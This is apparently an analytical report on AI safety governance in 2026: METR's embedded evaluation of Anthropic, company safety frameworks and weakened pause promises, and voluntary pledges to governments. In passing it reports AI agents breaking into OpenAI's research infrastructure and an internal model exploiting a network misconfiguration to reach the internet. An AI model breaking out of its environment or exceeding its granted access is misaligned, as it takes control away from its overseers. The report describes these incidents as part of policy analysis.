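Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version, went further, concluding from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall pace rather than on observations of current ones. The company had warned in an earlier filing that it might do so imminently, so METR's review may not have prompted the statement.

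This episode is good evidence that METR can reach conclusions its host might not like. It criticised the wording of a company that was giving it unusual access and could presumably have ended that access. Anthropic also deserves some credit, because it had the right to redact non-public information from the review but evidently left in the comparison with its private report. Without METR, outsiders could not have discovered the difference.

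METR's main conclusion reflected badly on the August report, but it also supported Amodei, who had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. A finding that undermined Anthropic's public position or gave the company a reason to delay a profitable model would be a harder test of independence.

The public also had to wait until November for a correction to the August wording. If METR is right about the pace of progress, that was long enough for about as much progress as six months would have brought at the old rate.

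### Who the evaluators depend on

Gyges (2026), a pseudonymous author, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, for several reasons. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

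Gyges considers METR's finances compromised as well. The free tokens would cost METR a lot of money to buy. METR also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. METR's other funding makes it less dependent on any one source. In August 2026, it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months.

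Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The funding chain is too indirect to show that METR fails this standard, but METR does depend on AI companies for the access its most valuable work requires. It publicly criticized Anthropic in May and November, which suggests that neither this dependence nor its social ties have stopped it from reporting bad news, though nobody can know whether it would have been harsher without them.

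Gyges' strongest objection is that Anthropic can withdraw the evaluators' access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR can publish its findings, subject to redactions, but can't make Anthropic change anything. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic somewhat. That might be enough to deter it while its rivals offer similar access, but might be only a weak deterrent if they stop.

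Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about that willingness. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported that month.

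According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company must be able to protect secrets, including from evaluators who haven't been cleared to see them. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, its remaining employees may now be more cautious with METR. At Anthropic, interviews helped METR interpret figures that would otherwise have been ambiguous. If interviewees are afraid to speak freely, an evaluator might not realise what they are leaving out.

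### Security theatre and proposed remedies

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Michael Feffer and colleagues, compared red-teaming exercises from industry and research. The exercises differed in their purpose, what the testers examined, who did the testing, what resources they had, and what happened to the results. Feffer and colleagues thought red-teaming could be useful, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to security theatre, which means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

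A company can say that outside experts red-teamed its model whether it gave ten people a weekend to try whatever prompts they liked or gave specialists two months and delayed its launch to fix what they found. If it announces nothing more, it gets the same credit either way.

This criticism applies more to vague announcements than to METR's recent work. METR discloses how long it spent, what it could see and who could redact its findings. Its exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI also found vulnerabilities that the companies had missed. But a company could leave such vulnerabilities unfixed and cite the exercise as proof of its openness.

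To prevent that, GovAI's proposal, by Charnock and colleagues, would have each company make a senior employee formally responsible for responding to evaluators' findings. The company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan and regular progress updates. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to its board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government body if everything else failed.

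The assessments would run continuously and cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models are aligned throughout their development. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give reasons for refusing a request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months.

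Companies could still redact sensitive information, but only under a narrowly defined right. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so a company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions, which METR already had the right to do in November. A narrower right to redact might have helped readers more, but perhaps not much, since Anthropic could plausibly have argued that such a right should protect details of how it speeds up research.

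Companies have reasons to resist some of this, since an evaluator who works in the office may overhear secrets unrelated to the assessment or find misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. These precautions seem reasonable, though a company could use some of them as a pretext for obstructing an assessment.

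More access also won't help evaluators who lack the skills to use it. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, argued about the arrangement at Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Charnock and colleagues expect assessments will increasingly need several organisations, because no single team will know enough about every risk.

Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal for outside audits appeared earlier in 2026, focus more on how much confidence an audit can justify. They define four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier companies and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

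METR's 2025 pilot would belong near the bottom of this scale because it relied on honest answers. The November assessment went further because METR could compare Anthropic's public wording with its private wording and data. But METR saw only the records that Anthropic agreed to share, so the assessment might not have caught a company willing to withhold or falsify records.

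## Safety frameworks: what happens when a promise becomes costly

METR thought Anthropic might already have passed one of its own capability thresholds by July 2026. If it has, Anthropic's safety framework determines what it must do next. Companies write these frameworks partly to settle such questions before a launch date or a competitor makes caution harder. Several have since rewritten the parts that could have burdened them most.

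### A conditional promise in five parts

A framework works as an if-then rule. Suppose a company promises that if its model doubles the share of novices who can complete the lab work for a known pathogen, it will hold the model back until its filters block 99% of requests for help with that work. The rule contains a capability threshold (the doubling), a test (a trial with novices) and a required safeguard (the filters). It also needs someone to decide whether the model has passed the threshold, and a procedure for changing the rule. A company that wants to release the model sooner could weaken any of these five parts. For example, it could choose an easier test, accept filters that block 95% of requests, or rewrite the rule a week before the launch.

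Real frameworks are much less exact. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework (July 2026) with OpenAI's (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's (September 2025).

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI and one for automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, among others |
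| Test | No fixed tests; staff write a reasoned case | Automated tests, with closer study by experts where needed | Regular early-warning tests |
| Safeguard | Anthropic's own plans, listed beside stricter steps it recommends to the whole industry | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, before release at High and also during development at Critical | Security measures, and a written safety case before release |
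| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Changing the rule | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership approves changes after the group's advice | The company reviews the text periodically |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable because tests go out of date quickly, as OpenAI found with the ones it dropped for Astra. But it also means outsiders can't tell in advance from the policy what result would oblige Anthropic to act.

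Anthropic issued five new versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and three of the four that followed the February rewrite changed a threshold. It published a list of changes with each version, so readers can at least follow what happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, warns that without such lists, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

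The penalty for breaking a framework is small, even where a law applies. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. 刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone would hardly explain why a company accepted a costly delay.

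### The promises to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause regardless of what anyone else did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise let the company deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place.

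Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises. In two situations, Anthropic now commits to delaying a model that crosses its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

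Suppose instead that Anthropic and two competitors are all a few months away from such a model, and one competitor has poor security. Anthropic has not promised to delay here, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. It might still delay, since it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its current promise doesn't cover. But a company is under most pressure not to pause when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, and the old promise would have applied in that situation.

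Anthropic says it dropped the promise because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument has some force, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it. Changing the text in advance was at least more honest than leaving the promise in place and breaking it later.

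In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the risk once a dangerous model is in circulation.

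These conditions limit how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 80. If a competitor released a similar model with a score of 30, OpenAI could go as low as 31, provided it judged that this added little risk. A competitor with the same rule couldn't respond by dropping below 31, which would prevent a downward spiral. But the least careful company would still determine how low the others could go.

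Google DeepMind made a similar change. In its first framework, from May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from crossing the threshold unprotected. In February 2025 it instead presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same. It reasoned that the protections would make society safer only if all the relevant companies used them.

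Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model whose critical risks it couldn't reduce. However, it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, reasoning that a model adds little danger if people could do the same harm without it. Meta's obligation could therefore disappear once a competitor released an equally dangerous model.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that all four companies had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. They argued that this "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, thought companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

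Russell's description is harsher than Anthropic's text, but it has some merit. Anthropic could now go ahead with a model that fell short of the standard it recommends to everyone else. It would have to explain publicly why the benefits justified the risks. If its case relied heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve. These are real checks, but they work inside the company, and outsiders can no longer cite a limit that Anthropic has promised not to exceed.

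Each company has a reasonable case for not stopping alone, and each can cite the others' unwillingness to stop. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a joint solution. According to 虎嗅网's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), he wanted frontier companies to agree on shared limits to their models' abilities, and not to cross them lightly until methods for understanding and monitoring models had improved enough.

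### Two attempts to grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and reasons that others can check. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which undermines the excuse that better promises are impractical. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices would score 75% against a median of 20%. A company can copy an audit committee or an executive risk officer from a bank. The gap was narrowest in risk analysis, at 39% against 17%, probably because nobody yet knows how to do this well for AI.

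Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without defining that limit, a company can't show that its thresholds are set at the right level. A company might decide, for instance, to accept no more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of contributing to a thousand deaths, then work out what protections this requires. Companies more often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most also avoided firm commitments to important actions such as pausing, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

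The study is limited because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote rather than what they did, and looked more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality. A company with careful staff but a sloppy document would score badly. The study also came out before Anthropic rewrote its framework, so Anthropic's first place reflects a policy that still contained the promise to pause.

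The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on six subjects, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic led with 2.66 out of 4, compared with 2.67 in the previous edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* lists this as a C+ and lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind at C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- for preparing for the most extreme risks, such as losing control of AI.

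Anthropic's score barely changed between editions, even though the company had dropped the promise that the reviewers most wanted it to restore. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, so improvements elsewhere may have offset this. Anyone who followed only the overall score would have missed one of the most important changes of the year.

The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and it still campaigns on the dangers of AI. Axios points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel less worried about catastrophe might well have given higher grades, though that doesn't make these grades wrong.

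The index also depends partly on companies' cooperation. Five of the nine completed the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. All three companies with failing grades were among those that didn't respond. Some of their low marks may therefore reflect missing information, but a company with good answers had an obvious reason to submit them.

Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers can adapt a model and add the safety controls they need, and that it sees a risk in a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. This is a fair objection to any indicator that assumes the developer controls how people use its model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no full safety framework, which the institute recommended it publish. If anything, a company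 that can't recall a model once it is released has more reason to decide beforehand which abilities would be too dangerous to release.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The most expensive safety decisions of the year came after that.

### Restricted releases and slower training

A company may make a sacrifice for safety because its framework requires it, because of an accident or public pressure, or because it suits the business. The framework is the most likely cause when the decision follows from a threshold in the text and the company would probably have chosen differently without one.

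Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 nearly meets this standard. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons, so it added the filters and security that its framework required. It might have added some filters anyway, but the framework probably affected how strong they were and when they had to be ready.

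Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had exempted more kinds of insider attack from this security standard. It reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that only a few employees would be able to steal a model. That reasoning is plausible, but because of the timing, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was fixing a badly designed rule or avoiding one it couldn't meet.

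In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. This was a bigger commercial sacrifice, and the company made it voluntarily, whereas the government ordered it to withdraw two models that June. But Anthropic's framework can't have required the restriction, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic has also met some of the smaller goals it now publishes alongside its framework. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks that met its target of matching everyone in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic set this goal itself, was moderately confident of reaching it from the start, and judged its own success. The work is useful, but it is weak evidence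 of what Anthropic would do if a promise threatened a launch.

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is a better test. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had broken into its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, for about two weeks on the newest models it was preparing for release. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI confined it to a more secure research environment.

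OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, named the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

The July pause was a response to an accident, and OpenAI would probably have taken it without a framework. The August restriction followed from a threshold in the April 2025 framework, which required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI restricted work on Astra but did not stop it. Because the evidence was still preliminary, it could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun. The effect of such a commitment therefore depends heavily on when the company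 decides that its model has reached the threshold.

The restriction appears to have had a modest effect on OpenAI's research overall, based on the company's own figures. In the week after 7 August, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). Other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the fall.

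Those figures suggest an overall drop of about 2%. If Astra-class models started with 100 units, they lost 59.2, and the other models gained about 50. Since that gain was 17.2%, the other models must have started with roughly 290 units, so the total fell from about 390 to about 381. The restriction delayed work on OpenAI's most advanced models, but the company kept most of its computers busy with other research.

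Some observers suspected that OpenAI had other motives. Liu Xiaojie, who wrote the report on Anthropic's revenue, noted that some online commenters had asked how outsiders could verify that the new protections were good enough. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard explanation for a disappointing training run. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, as its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second.

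*AI巨头放缓先进模型开发“虚与实* (杜, 2026), a commentary for a Chinese business newspaper, argues that financial returns are the deeper motive for slowing development. Training a new frontier model is expensive and the gains are shrinking, so slowing down saves money immediately and lets a company present slower growth as responsibility. A company that slowed down alone would look weak, but if several call for it together, it looks like an industry-wide decision.

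This account explains why the companies might like the idea of slowing down, but it fits OpenAI's August figures poorly. A company trying to save money would not have reassigned 85% of the computing power it had freed. The new monitoring was also expensive, at an estimated 20% or so of the computing used by the work it covered. But the same figures also weaken the most generous reading, because a company gives up less by pausing a project if it can use the computers for other projects.

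OpenAI made two more sacrifices in September. On the 20th, one of its internal research models used a mistake in the company's network settings to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most advanced models. On the 28th, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, around the time of reports that warnings from staff had been ignored. Cancelling a release is a larger sacrifice than pausing research, because customers and investors notice. But the September training pause, like the one in July, followed an escape, and a framework should lead a company to act before one happens.

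### Anthropic passes its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was the first big test of its rewritten framework. The threshold is met if AI helps double the pace of progress, or if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. If the company normally used three times as much computing power each year and made its methods three times as efficient, its combined yearly gain would be ninefold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace would have doubled if Anthropic achieved about that much in one year. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

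In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the definition so that AI's contribution to the company's research would count only if the overall pace of research rose. If AI greatly sped up the research but a shortage of computing power slowed it by the same amount, this would not count. Anthropic said that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that this had proved difficult to define.

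A critic could easily have seen this as Anthropic changing the criteria to suit itself again. But four months later, Anthropic stated in its 10 November securities filing that it had met the threshold anyway. The company was about to sell shares to the public and could be liable for misleading investors, so securities law may have prompted the disclosure as much as the framework did.

The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

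The difference affects what Anthropic has to do. Its framework requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. The promises to delay also apply to such models. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold because of its general pace, but no existing model has, the company could argue that it does not yet have to get a review.

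The promises to delay probably didn't apply either. They can cover a model Anthropic is about to develop, but only if the company is clearly ahead or its competitors are all demonstrably careful. Dario Amodei has described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and few people would call all of them careful after that summer's breaches. The older version of the framework might have forced a pause at this point, unless Anthropic already had the required protections in place.

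On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He added that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

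Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It would also try a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law that would set this wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

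The delay set Anthropic back if its competitors kept training. Moving more than 100 people away from building models may set it back further, because that change continues after the six-week delay ends. Even so, the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes. But if investors reward delays, even a careless company might announce one, which would make a delay weaker evidence of care.

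The decision also complicates Anthropic's reason for dropping its old promise. In February, the company argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe, but in November it unilaterally stopped training its next model for six weeks. Amodei might reply that a pause that short would keep Anthropic at the frontier, while a longer one would not. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

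Some critics think this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not lead China by many years, so Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, want AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. In their view, even the old promise would not have been enough, because one company can't delay AI development for that long.

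The framework is hard to credit for the November delay, because its text didn't require one and Amodei presented the delay as a new and higher standard. The framework may still have helped indirectly, because it made Anthropic keep asking whether AI was doubling its pace and because it recommends better security and alignment for companies that reach this point. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version as current. Unless the company adds the higher standard to the framework, nobody will be able to use the framework to check whether Anthropic has met that standard when training resumes.

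## Pledges to governments and international safety declarations

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its leadership agrees. A promise made to a government alongside competitors should be harder to drop, because others have the text and may object. Since 2023, governments have obtained several such promises from AI companies and signed declarations with one another.

### Declarations by states and pledges by companies

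In a declaration, states set out what they agree on and intend to do. Officials negotiate the wording, and leaders or ministers endorse it, usually at a summit. None of the AI safety declarations is a treaty, and companies have no duties under them. In a pledge, companies themselves promise to do certain things, and one or more governments announce who has signed. A company that breaks a pledge faces no set penalty.

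On the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced a pledge by sixteen companies, and the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration. Ministers agreed on a further statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Text | Who signed | What they promised |
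|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, and Apple in 2024 | They "commit to" red-teaming and "work toward" sharing information |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | An agenda of "identifying" shared risks and "building" policies |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | They "affirm our common dedication" to cooperation |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | They "undertake" to develop AI responsibly and to publish a safety framework |
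| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or Britain | Shared priorities for inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | They "take note of" voluntary initiatives |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, 2026 | At least 11 companies | To study how people use AI and to test it in more languages |

### The White House commitments

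Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a GovAI commentary, Ee and O'Brien thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any that companies had already released, so it would not apply if a signatory released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

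Some of the eight commitments are much firmer than others. Companies "commit to" red-teaming by their own staff and by outsiders, but they only "work toward" sharing information about dangers with governments and each other. They also "commit generally" to empowering the teams that deal with abuse of their products, wording so vague that almost any action could satisfy it.

The White House set up no way to monitor these commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive check two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned phrases from the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then checked each of the 16 companies against these indicators, using evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024 and ignoring leaks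 and press reports.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which suggests companies could also have read them differently.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple did worst with four points, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

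Some of the points were easy to get. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and similar ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models received the points automatically. Without the four indicators for this commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%. Every company got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the American government's AI institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

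Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 23%, because Palantir has full marks in one table but is counted among the eleven in the text.) Companies averaged 35% for red-teaming and 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

### What the scores can and cannot establish

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish evidence. A company might guard its weights extremely well and still score zero because it had never described how, perhaps with good reason, since a detailed description could help a thief.

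Security doesn't explain all the zero scores, though. Wang and colleagues note that each indicator on protecting model weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something safely. Secrecy is an even worse excuse for the eight companies that scored zero on outside reporting, because that commitment asked them to reward people who find flaws, and few people will submit reports to a reward programme they don't know about.

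A point can also be misleading, because it rests on what the company wrote about itself. The researchers gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But Salesforce, which cited its reward programme for reporting flaws, got no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

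The study can't show what the companies would have done if they hadn't signed. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they had strong commercial reasons to do anyway. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

This study covers only signatories, at a single date, unlike the studies of Responsible Care. To estimate the effect of signing, researchers would also need scores from before July 2023 and for companies that never signed, such as Mistral and xAI. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a pledge, partly to clarify what they changed because of the pledge.

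Wang and colleagues also summarise an earlier check by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä. A year after the first seven companies signed, she asked them what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research but less on sharing information, outside reporting and public reporting. The two checks agree fairly well about where the companies were weakest, although both depend on the companies' own accounts.

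### Bletchley and Seoul

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, states committed to an agenda of "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and developing policies in response. They also wanted more transparency from the companies building frontier models, but those companies did not sign the declaration. Companies made separate promises at the summit, including one to give access to models before release, which three of them were reportedly slow to keep.

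The leaders' declaration in Seoul mostly repeated what states had agreed at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. The ministers' statement went further. The law firm Freshfields reports that 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose severe risks, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join the ministers' statement.

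The companies' pledge was more demanding. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, signatories promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they will stay below them. If they can't stay below them, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, so outsiders knew what document to expect and by when.

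The pledge still leaves most of the decisions to the company. The company sets its own risk thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its safeguards have kept risk below them. It can withhold sensitive commercial information if it thinks disclosure would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. It has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models. Its approach "may evolve", as long as it publishes its reasons.

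That last provision became important when companies rewrote their frameworks. The Seoul pledge makes no exception for companies whose competitors continue despite the risks, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have since made some of their protections or promises to pause depend on what other developers do. They explained the changes publicly, as the pledge requires, and could argue that only their approach had evolved. A critic could reply that the promise not to build a model with intolerable risks was the pledge's substance, and that a competitor's recklessness doesn't make such a model safer. The critic's reading seems closer to the text, but no one has the authority to settle the question.

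### Who met the Seoul deadline

The deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. METR noted in August 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed, so those policies can't be credited to the pledge.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Ten were among the original sixteen, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. The pledge could have prompted at most nine of the frameworks. It probably did prompt several, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, more than eight months after the pledge, and might well have taken longer without a deadline.

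METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what the signatories have published, names six companies without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Two others had done part of the work. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. METR counts xAI among the twelve that published a framework, but lists its document as a draft.

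Some of the missing companies might argue that they had nothing to report. The pledge applies only to frontier models, which it defines as models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and several signatories were well behind. If that argument is right, signing the pledge committed those companies to little.

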